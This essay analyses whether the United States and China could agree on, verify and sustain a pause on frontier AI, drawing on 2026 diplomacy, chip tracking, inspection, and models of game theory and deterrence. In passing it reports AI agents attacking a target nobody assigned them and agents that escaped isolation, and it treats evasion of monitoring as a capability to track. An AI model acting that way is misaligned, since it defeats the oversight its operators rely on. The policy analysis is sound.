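Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he did not say what these were. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that none of the written statements included this agreement. The agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI but would not limit how capable AI becomes.

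Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal is a series of checkpoints, but it could become a pause if no company met the conditions for passing the next limit.

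Amodei published a second essay the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic would begin with a small version of this limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic would also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

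Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. He supposes that self-improvement takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits would come close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. All these figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits.

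A delay of 12 to 18 months would also exceed the American lead over China, which McGuire puts at about eight months and MIRI at about six. By Amodei's reasoning, the United States could not slow down that much alone. It would have to extend its lead, which Beijing would resist, or persuade China to slow down too.

In the second essay, Amodei still called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he wrote that if a pause was truly global, verifiable and included China, "then yes, we should do it". He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low, particularly the chances of keeping it in place" for long, but said it was worth trying, as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He opposed a pause by American companies alone. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development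 if China does* (2026), he thought a more realistic outcome was that export and security controls would constrain China while the Communist Party limited AI to protect itself.

China's foreign ministry replied on 8 December. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for a global governance framework based on broad consensus and for measures to keep AI from getting out of control. She said governments had to judge accurately how much to regulate. She neither accepted nor rejected a pause. Her tone was friendlier than Guo's in September, but she was answering a question about a company executive's post. Agreeing that AI should be controlled did not commit China to anything.

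### Defence, control, communication and restraint

The table sorts the year's main acts by type and by whether they came before late July, when the break-in became a public issue, or later.

| Type of response | April to mid-July | Late July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | American meeting with banks; planned US-China protocol against misuse by non-state groups | American warning about Chinese copying of AI models; Chinese security minister's call for a system to manage AI risks |
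| Domestic control | Order on early access; forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models; limited release of GPT-5.6 | Voluntary accord with six companies; Sanders-Casar bill, not passed |
| Communication | US-China talks on guardrails | Incident channel; plan for better military crisis communications; talks on "joint guardrails" |
| Restraint on development | Anthropic's call for the option to pause | OpenAI's temporary training pause; Anthropic's waiting period and training delay |

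The clearest change after the break-in was that a general discussion led to a specific communication channel. The US government had taken its most forceful action earlier, when it made Anthropic withdraw two finished models for nearly three weeks. This showed that it would restrain an American company when it was worried enough about what a model could do, but it controlled only the models' release, not the training of their successors. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for early access, according to The Information. A secret framework cannot reassure Beijing that American companies are being careful.

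All the restraints on development listed in the table came from companies. After the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work, but only briefly and on terms they set themselves.

The defensive measures were mostly meetings and warnings. In September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. Later in the year, after AI produced advances in breaking encryption, the National Security Agency urged organisations to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Some of these steps would reduce the harm from dangerous AI, but they are weak evidence that the scare led states to invest in countermeasures instead of negotiating a pause, because they reveal little about how much either government spent on defences.

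### The reasons officials gave

On 8 September, Bessent gave the most direct official reason for refusing a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Axios reported both remarks.

Bessent's remarks are good evidence that doubt about China affected the American position, but that doubt was not quite about verification. He said that China would not pause at all, not that it would sign an agreement and cheat undetected. Better inspection would reduce the fear of secret cheating, but it would not persuade a government that refused to join. His second remark was about how much the United States would lose if China overtook it, not how likely China was to cheat.

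His earlier statements suggest that he held this view before the July incident. In May he prioritized keeping the American lead and warned against stifling innovation. After the break-in he proposed more communication but did not change course. A government that distrusts its rival can reasonably do both, since a false promise to report accidents would harm it much less than a false promise to stop training.

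Trump's public argument relied even less on verification. On 13 September he played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying the United States was leading China and "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that wants to win has a reason to continue developing AI even if inspectors could detect every violation. The News International reports that Trump also rejected a pause because it would give China an edge. That objection is strong against a pause by the United States alone but much weaker against one that bound both countries.

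Objections about cheating came more clearly from outside government. AI Frontiers describes the usual argument that the United States could not be sure China was slowing down, because the Chinese state could fake records of its chips' activity. Some people who make this argument want a slowdown themselves. Amodei also stressed that compliance would be hard to check, but in December he seemed even more worried about whether an agreement would last.

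Chinese officials objected on different grounds, and their public statements in September concerned containment and confrontation. Lee thinks each country is trying to stop the other from gaining control of a technology they both depend on. China may also doubt that the United States would keep its word, but its spokespeople did not give that as their reason. China's position is therefore weak evidence that fear of cheating was the deciding factor.

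### Other explanations

Commercial pressure shaped what the companies were willing to do. Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market flotation when Amodei published his first essay, and it completed the largest on record in November. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of calling for safety in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it, and cited OpenAI's efforts against compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. But Altman postponed OpenAI's flotation and said the company could do its safety work better if it stayed private. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period. Investors evidently did not think such a small limit would be expensive, though a long pause would be.

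Financial motives explain less about the governments' behaviour than about the companies'. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected that the companies wanted regulation because it might protect them from competitors. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for Washington. The companies had some reason to wait, because companies that agree to hold back a product risk prosecution under competition law. But Altman said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety, which weakens that excuse.

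Officials may also have thought the incidents were manageable. The small amount of damage supports this explanation, as do Trump's reliance on companies to supervise themselves and the government's response in June, when it restricted the particular models it was worried about and then let them return. Bessent's proposal for national security incident alerts suggests he thought worse accidents were possible, but he probably expected warnings and domestic controls to be enough to deal with them. A government with that view would reject a pause even if it trusted China completely.

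People also disagreed about what had happened. Amodei saw a failure of alignment that could have occurred at any company, while Sacks wondered whether the calls for restraint were an "election-season psyop" and the Global Times saw a plan to contain China. American officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents at the September talks, according to a Nikkei report cited by Stanciuc. Misuse implies that a person directs the agents, but the agents at Hugging Face attacked a target nobody had given them. Governments that think mainly about misuse will try to stop criminals and hostile states, and will see less reason to slow their own laboratories.

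The lack of a government-backed pause proposal also mattered a great deal. The employees asked for tools, the company leaders asked for a slower pace, and Bessent offered alerts. MIRI had published a complete draft treaty, but no government sponsored it. Amodei did not endorse even a conditional pause until December, after both autumn meetings between Trump and Xi. Kingdon's theory would predict this result, since an incident channel was ready to adopt and no government had sponsored a pause.

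This explanation overlaps with doubt about China, because an official who thinks Beijing would refuse has little reason to draft an offer. Observers could tell the two apart if Washington proposed a pause with detailed inspection terms and Beijing had to respond. China might refuse to join, accept the pause but reject the inspectors, or demand chips in return, and each answer would reveal a different obstacle. Washington's public offers in 2026 covered only warnings and talks, so Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause remains untested.

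## Whether cheating on a pause would be caught and punished

If China did agree to a pause, each government would want evidence that the other's laboratories had stopped. Inspectors would have to establish how many advanced chips exist, where they are, what they are running, and whether anyone is continuing forbidden research that needs few chips. Counting the chips is the easiest of these jobs, because only a handful of factories make them, and finding the research is the hardest.

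*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods by how much cooperation they require from the suspected country. A state can use satellites and spies without the other government's permission, but inspections require it, and devices built into chips require rules about how companies make the chips. A distrustful government would prefer the methods it can use alone, but those reveal the least about what a data centre is doing.

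### Finding the chips

Chip accounting begins by comparing the number of chips in factory records with the number that owners declare to inspectors. The difference is the most that anyone can be hiding. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. They could probably trace much of the rest too, leaving about a million untraced.

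That is only 5% of the total, but a tenth of it would be enough for a cluster of 100,000 chips. A cluster of that many H100s could cross the upper training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three hours. Accounting can therefore rule out a very large secret programme but not a serious violation. The accounting could start at once, since manufacturers already keep the records. For chips made in China, though, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories or have to trust what the factories told them.

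Inspectors also need to know that declared chips stay where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers how the United States could check this for chips it sells abroad. Visits and video inspections are fairly well established. A newer idea is to ask an owner to send back particular chips at short notice, which would be hard for a smuggler who had already moved them. Export enforcement could serve as a trial for a later treaty, but an imperfect one, because a company that wants to keep buying chips has more reason to cooperate than a government hiding a weapons programme.

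A chip could also report its own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that answer signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough answer proves the chip is near the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Existing chips probably lack the protection to prevent this.

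Satellites and electricity data can reveal undeclared data centres. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A thousand need only 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories use. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that inspectors could not completely rule it out. Some of the methods it considers require flights over the other country or help from its electricity companies, which a cheating government would be unlikely to provide.

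States can already use satellites, but satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is running a forbidden training run or a busy shopping website. Developers can also link several smaller sites to train one model. Scher and Thiergart mention sites with around 5,000 chips each, and would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings.

### Checking what the chips are doing

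Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips, install cameras and examine the connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as usable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A large cluster could complete a banned run between two weekly visits. Under a stricter system, inspectors would also make surprise visits, take sample chips apart and watch constantly for deception, but no organisation can yet run such a system.

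Monitoring devices are meant to fill the gaps between visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that calculates a short code, or fingerprint, from all the data entering and leaving a cluster. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but altered data would produce a different one, so the owner can't later substitute a false record. To learn what the cluster did, inspectors would still have to compare the fingerprints with the owner's account, for instance by rerunning a sample of the declared work. Both governments would have to trust the computers that did this, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

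They think a simpler device is promising. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out only text. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but allow each group only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The groups could then run existing models but not combine efficiently for a large training run. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors don't have to see code. But 128 H100s working alone could still cross MIRI's upper limit in about three months.

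In 2024, most such devices were years from use, according to Scher and Thiergart. In August 2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by developers of verification tools, was still asking governments and companies which claims they most wanted to check. All these devices are also limited to monitoring the computers they are attached to.

### Finding forbidden research

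Chips are the only part of AI research that leaves much physical trace, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that research needs relatively few of them. Inspectors would therefore have to look for the people doing the research. They could interview researchers and those close to them, offer anonymous channels for whistleblowers, and watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals. They could also set up a fake secret project to see who tried to join.

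Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can uncover almost any kind of violation, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation. If each of 200 people had a 0.5% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, inspectors would have a 63% chance of hearing about it that year. With 50 people, the chance would be only 22%. AI agents make detection less likely, because a project that uses them for most of its work needs fewer people. A Chinese engineer who talked to American inspectors might also expect to be charged with espionage, and an American who revealed a classified project to Chinese inspectors could certainly expect the same.

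### Whole-lab inspection

Most monitoring devices are meant to let inspectors check compliance without learning secrets. The August essay in AI Frontiers suggests letting inspectors see nearly everything instead. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier AI companies and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could question employees and examine hardware, and AI agents would help them search the records. They would see about as much as a company's head of security but could not operate anything.

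According to the essay, none of this needs new technology. AI companies already log their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors with access to these records could enforce much more specific rules than a limit on training compute, such as a ban on AI agents doing AI research by themselves, or a list of skills that developers are allowed to teach a model after its initial training.

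The claim is convincing for laboratories that both sides know about, provided that the records are accurate and complete. But OpenAI could not keep about 1,200 of its own agents isolated from one another in July, and inspectors who relied on similar internal monitoring might miss similar behaviour. A government planning to cheat would also do the forbidden work at a hidden site. To detect such sites, the essay relies on chip records, satellites and electricity data, all of which have gaps.

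Whole-lab inspection would also expose trade secrets. The essay argues that these already leak when employees change jobs, spies bribe insiders and hackers break in. This is partly true, but a spy gets fragments and may be arrested, while an inspector would get an orderly, current and legal view of everything. That access also weakens the essay's comparison with the Russian and American inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads, because an expert who read a lab's code would learn a good deal about how to build its models, while counting warheads doesn't teach anyone how to build one.

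Companies are careful even with friendly outsiders. Anthropic let the evaluators see internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence they found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Chinese inspectors would report to the government of a rival developer. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators that Anthropic has promised to embed will have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This will be useful practice for inspections, but with evaluators the company has chosen.

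### When better inspection makes agreement harder

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the monitoring it needs can endanger the state being monitored. A state must see enough of its rival to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. The two can agree only if some level of access is enough to verify compliance without exposing too much, and for some technologies no such level may exist.

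Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*, an essay in War on the Rocks. Missile silos are easy to monitor because they are large, stay in one place and have a single use. Biological weapons are at the other extreme because their equipment also has peaceful uses. Daley puts AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

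Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and propose an "AI cartel" instead. Leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running the two on different hardware. This might calm some military fears but would do nothing about a dangerous civilian model.

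Daley's main claim is that the problems make one another worse. AI helps inspectors spot a forbidden run, but it also helps them work out other things from the same data. A record of when chips were busy, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might reveal when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspected government therefore shares less, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then demand more access, which makes the inspected government worry more about spying.

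Opponents of a pause can always find a reason to ask for more verification. During the test-ban talks, experts knew that a country could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed that this was possible, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. Scientists could narrow the disagreement, but politicians had to decide how much risk to accept.

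Daley describes a plausible danger, though he doesn't show that it has happened with AI, and some improvements are more prone to it than others. A camera that sees more increases both assurance and exposure, but a device that proves a cluster stayed below a limit without revealing anything else increases only assurance. Daley wants devices with this quality, which he calls "filterability", but says nobody knows whether they would work against a hostile state. He also analyses a milder agreement than a pause, under which countries would only have to declare large training runs in advance and let others monitor them.

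### What researchers from both countries think is feasible

Chinese and Western researchers examined the options together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They think verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate on risks that cross borders. Governments would first turn a broad goal, such as developing AI carefully, into concrete claims that somebody can check, such as that a certain data centre is only running existing models.

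Shih and colleagues set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Whole-lab inspection relies mainly on oversight, fingerprinting on proof, and chip tracking on infrastructure. The researchers judge that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding practical arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies. This supports starting joint tests now, but it doesn't show that the two countries could already enforce a full pause.

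Other assessments are similar. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, though some would need heavy investment. Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Governments are reluctant to give that access. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once leaders want to. Seismologists worked together for two decades on detecting nuclear tests, which is far too long for AI.

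The institutions are also not ready. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and armed services have a stake in AI policy, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier risks. American inspectors might therefore have no counterpart who could settle a disputed finding. The paper predicts that a layered set of channels will emerge over one to two years, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

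Better verification tools might not change leaders' minds. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that there is no clear consensus on how much a tested, ready system would change political decisions.

### What the limit should measure

A pause also needs a number that inspectors can compare with a limit. MIRI's draft treaty counts the operations used in training, but Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that this count has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Developers now get much of their progress from reasoning training after the initial run, from synthetic data and from using one model to teach another. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations to train than the 10²⁶ threshold in a 2023 US executive order, even though some advanced the frontier.

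OpenAI's chief scientist therefore wants to measure the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose the text contains N words, and the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities of p₁ to p_N. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave every correct word a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely words. Better models score lower on both. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits defined by perplexity and other measurements. Unlike a limit on operations, a perplexity limit would detect a developer who found a way to train the same model using fewer operations.

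Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea but points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and would have reached a limit first, although it scored only 137 to o3's 149.

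Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. Keeping the test questions secret would not help much, because developers would want their models to score badly. He also thinks a limit on the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misbehaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some of the recent incidents.

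Besides loss, he would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that loss leaves out at least half of what matters. He adds that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into pieces differently, but he still considers loss a useful measure.

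Pachocki and Kaplan mainly have in mind companies that want to slow down together. If governments that distrust each other used either of their approaches, inspectors could test only the models they knew about. A limit on operations also lets inspectors stop a training run before it finishes, whereas a capability test usually needs a model that already exists. A pause would probably have to limit operations and use the other measures to show when that limit had become too high.

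### Catching a violation in time

Inspectors have to find a violation while other countries can still do something about it. Daley points out that if inspectors find a forbidden model only after its makers have trained and copied it, they learn of the violation too late for the discovery to serve as a warning. The faster a secret programme can work, the less time inspectors have.

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is six months ahead when the pause begins, and that China secretly continues at a quarter of full speed. It will draw level after 24 months. If inspectors have a 60% chance of finding the programme in any year, it stays hidden for one year 40% of the time and for two years 16% of the time. A secret American programme working at the same speed would double the American lead over those two years. In general, with a lead of g months, a secret programme at a fraction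 s of full speed and a yearly chance of detection p, the chance that the programme catches up undetected is

u = (1 − p)^(g / 12s)

The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Situation | Months needed | Yearly chance of detection | Chance of catching up undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 24 | 60% | 16% |
| Cheaper training doubles the programme's speed | 12 | 60% | 40% |
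| Cheaper training allows a smaller site, which is harder to find | 24 | 30% | 49% |
| Both of these | 12 | 30% | 70% |
| All AI research becomes seven times faster | 3.4 | 60% | 77% |
| Inspectors become much better | 24 | 90% | 1% |

If all AI research became twice as fast, the programme would again need only 12 months, as in the second row. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. The sevenfold figure comes from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That is one measure at one company, so the sevenfold row is an extreme case. A pause that stopped open research would slow these trends, but a secret programme could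 still use existing AI systems to speed up its own work.

The last row uses a figure from nuclear inspections, where inspectors aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). Nobody has comparable evidence for AI inspections, and the 60% is invented.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It treats the chance of discovery in each year as independent, although a programme that is well hidden in its first year is probably well hidden in its second. If half of all secret programmes have a 90% yearly chance of discovery and the other half only 30%, the average is still 60%, but a quarter of programmes would go undetected for two years. The calculation also counts discovery in the last week as a success. If other countries need six months to respond, they must find the programme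 within 18 months, and it would escape 25% of the time. If cheaper training shortened the programme to 12 months, they would have only six months to find it, and it would escape 63% of the time.

In the earlier example of a government choosing between defences and a pause, the highest risk of successful cheating it could accept was 15% before the scare and 35% after it. If the rival was certain to try cheating, this section's starting case would be slightly too risky before the scare but acceptable afterwards, while a programme twice as fast would be too risky both before and after. If the rival had only an even chance of trying, all the risks would halve, and even the faster programme would be acceptable after the scare. Inspection therefore has to be good enough to discourage cheating as well as catch it, and how well it discourages cheating also depends on the punishment.

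### What would happen to a cheat

A country gains by cheating if the prize outweighs the risk of punishment. If overtaking its rival is worth G and its chance of staying hidden is u, the harm from punishment must exceed G × u / (1 − u) to deter it. If G is 100, this threshold is 19 in the starting case, 67 if the programme works twice as fast, and 233 if its site is also harder to find. The thresholds double if the country thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will carry out the punishment. When inspection is weak, deterrence therefore requires very harsh threats, which governments are usually less willing to carry out.

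Suspending the pause is the easiest threat to believe, because the cheated country would be resuming its own work, which it would probably want to do anyway. If it discovers a rival's secret programme after six months, and that programme ran at a quarter of full speed, the rival has gained only a month and a half of full-speed work. But a government that joined because it feared losing control of AI would bring that danger back by suspending the pause, so it might hesitate over a small or doubtful violation. Daley wants lighter penalties available too, such as closer inspection or a temporary loss of access to the other country's markets.

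Export controls could stop a country that cheats from getting more chips, but not from using those it already has. The United States has also already carried out much of this threat by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. It could threaten more if the pause first allowed those sales, as MIRI's draft would. Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that such pressure weakens over time. Within a year of the United States tightening its controls, China's SMIC was making the kind of advanced phone chip for Huawei that the controls were supposed to prevent. He concludes that AI agreements can copy the red lines and crisis channels of nuclear arms control but not its power of enforcement, because nobody can inspect a model the way they can inspect a reactor. This is too sweeping for large training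 runs, which still need thousands of chips that few companies can make, but about right for research that needs hardly any.

Broader trade sanctions would hurt the violator more, but also the country imposing them. They work slowly and need allies who accept the evidence. A government that learned of a secret laboratory from a spy might have to choose between convincing its allies and protecting the spy. The threat of sanctions is most believable when the violation is large and inspectors from both countries have seen it.

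Sabotage could work much faster. AI Frontiers suggests corrupting the data in a training run or attacking the chips with software, much as the Stuxnet virus damaged Iranian centrifuges. The collection by Kreps and colleagues points out that it is hard to prove who carried out a covert attack. A government that expects to avoid blame has less reason to fear retaliation, so it may be more willing to act. But if the cheating state mistakes the sabotage for an ordinary fault, it will not be deterred and will start again. An open attack would make the reason clear but carry a much greater risk of war between nuclear powers. Neither kind of attack would help much after training has finished, because the cheating state may already have copied the model to other sites.

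## Whether a pause would last

Inspectors can catch a government that cheats on a pause, but they can't stop one from openly withdrawing. A government may want to withdraw because its rival is catching up or because a new president dislikes the deal. If both sides foresee this when they negotiate, they may refuse a pause that both would prefer to a race.

### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of this difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why two states that agree about which is stronger would fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. Part of his answer is that a state cannot bind itself in advance to behave well once it becomes more powerful.

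In a made-up example, states A and B are dividing something worth 1 a year to whoever holds all of it. Each year counts for 90% of the one before, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. B has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but A is growing, and from next year B's chance will be 30%. A war would subtract 2 from what each side ends up with.

- If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4, and A can expect 2.
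- A permanent equal split would give each of them 5, so both prefer it to war.
- Next year, however, fighting would bring B only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. A could then leave B a tenth of the total each year, and B would have to accept.
- Even if A hands over everything this year, B gets 1 now and 0.9 from all later years, or 1.9 in total.

B therefore attacks now. In Fearon's notation, this happens when

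δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war and δ is the weight on the next year. Here the left side is 0.23 and the right side 0.02. Nobody has lied or misjudged anything. B doesn't even expect A to attack later. It fears the peace it would have to accept.

Fearon's argument about war can also explain why a state might break an AI pause. American officials might expect China to have far more chips in two years, and to demand better terms then by threatening to leave. China could not credibly promise otherwise, so the United States might prefer to race while it is ahead. Chinese officials could have the same worry about American chips. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to war itself and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before one state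 builds superintelligence.

Fearon also explains why the threat of retaliation may not help. He imagines two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day doesn't make them safer, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. The RAND model in which countries punish a cheat by racing from then on has the same limit, since it works only if the cheated country is still able to race.

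### Fearon on artificial general intelligence

Thirty years later, Fearon wrote about AGI for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks a lead in AI would shift military power less than many governments fear. He doesn't apply the commitment problem there, but his conclusion is relevant to it.

His reason is that AGI would not let a country conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. To disarm such a rival, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers almost at once, in an operation nobody can rehearse. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the rival could retaliate in other ways, such as smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon compares great-power wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which a weaker state that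 cares more about the outcome can bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous.

If Fearon is right, the United States and China would each lose less by being overtaken and gain less by breaking out of a pause, so a pause would be easier to keep. But he accepts that better targeting could help China in an attack on Taiwan, and that states might respond to new threats by changing their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Leaders may also act on fears he considers exaggerated, as Mueller warns in the same collection. And Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own aims, the danger that gives a pause most of its value.

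### How a pause weakens with time

A ban on training stops models from improving, but companies can keep buying chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how this affects a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind.

In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. It would take longer than six months because 81% of the follower's early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day of the pause, the leader therefore has 12 months to find out and respond. Compute doubles every six months throughout, even during the pause, so the leader would have 8.6 months if the follower restarted after a year of honest compliance and 5.7 months after two years, although neither country's models would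 have changed during the pause.

Gan then asks when inspection stops being worth its cost. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it breaks out undetected. Breaking out is therefore not worth trying if the chance of discovery is at least 32%. As the time available to discover a breakout shrinks, inspectors must search harder to maintain that chance, which raises the cost of inspection. By about month 19, that cost exceeds the 1.5 that each country gains by pausing instead of racing. The table shows how this date changes in a planned 36-month pause.

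| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| No change | 19 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 32, the end of the model's range |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 11 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 11 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth starting |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 26 |

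The payoffs are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is itself a strategic defeat, although in the same simulation a leader that waits and restarts on schedule still reaches the most advanced AI first. A visible lead can stay the same while the time to respond shrinks, and this part of the argument doesn't depend on the payoffs.

In Gan's model, a cap on chip production, which the MIRI draft allows, would remove this time limit on a pause. Better training methods could still create another, so the cap would have to be combined with the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

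A pause may lose political support before its technical measures fail. Any five-year pause would have to survive at least one American presidential election. Public alarm would probably fade sooner, and a successful pause would speed this up by preventing the incidents that remind people why they wanted it.

### How earlier agreements fared

Two of the agreements below ended openly, one survived while a leading member secretly violated it, and one has mostly held.

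| Agreement | How long it held | What ended or weakened it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing moratorium | Nearly three years, 1958–61 | The Soviet Union resumed testing | Changed interests |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Nearly fifteen years, 1922–36 | Japan gave notice and left | Changed interests |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force since 1975, but violated by the Soviet Union until about 1992 | A secret weapons programme | Poor detection and weak enforcement |
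| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Has mostly held |

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the closest precedent for an AI pause agreed in a hurry. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, with no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to announce it first. By 1961 the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin, France had begun testing, and Soviet designers had new bombs to try. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It tested dozens more that autumn, including the largest ever exploded.

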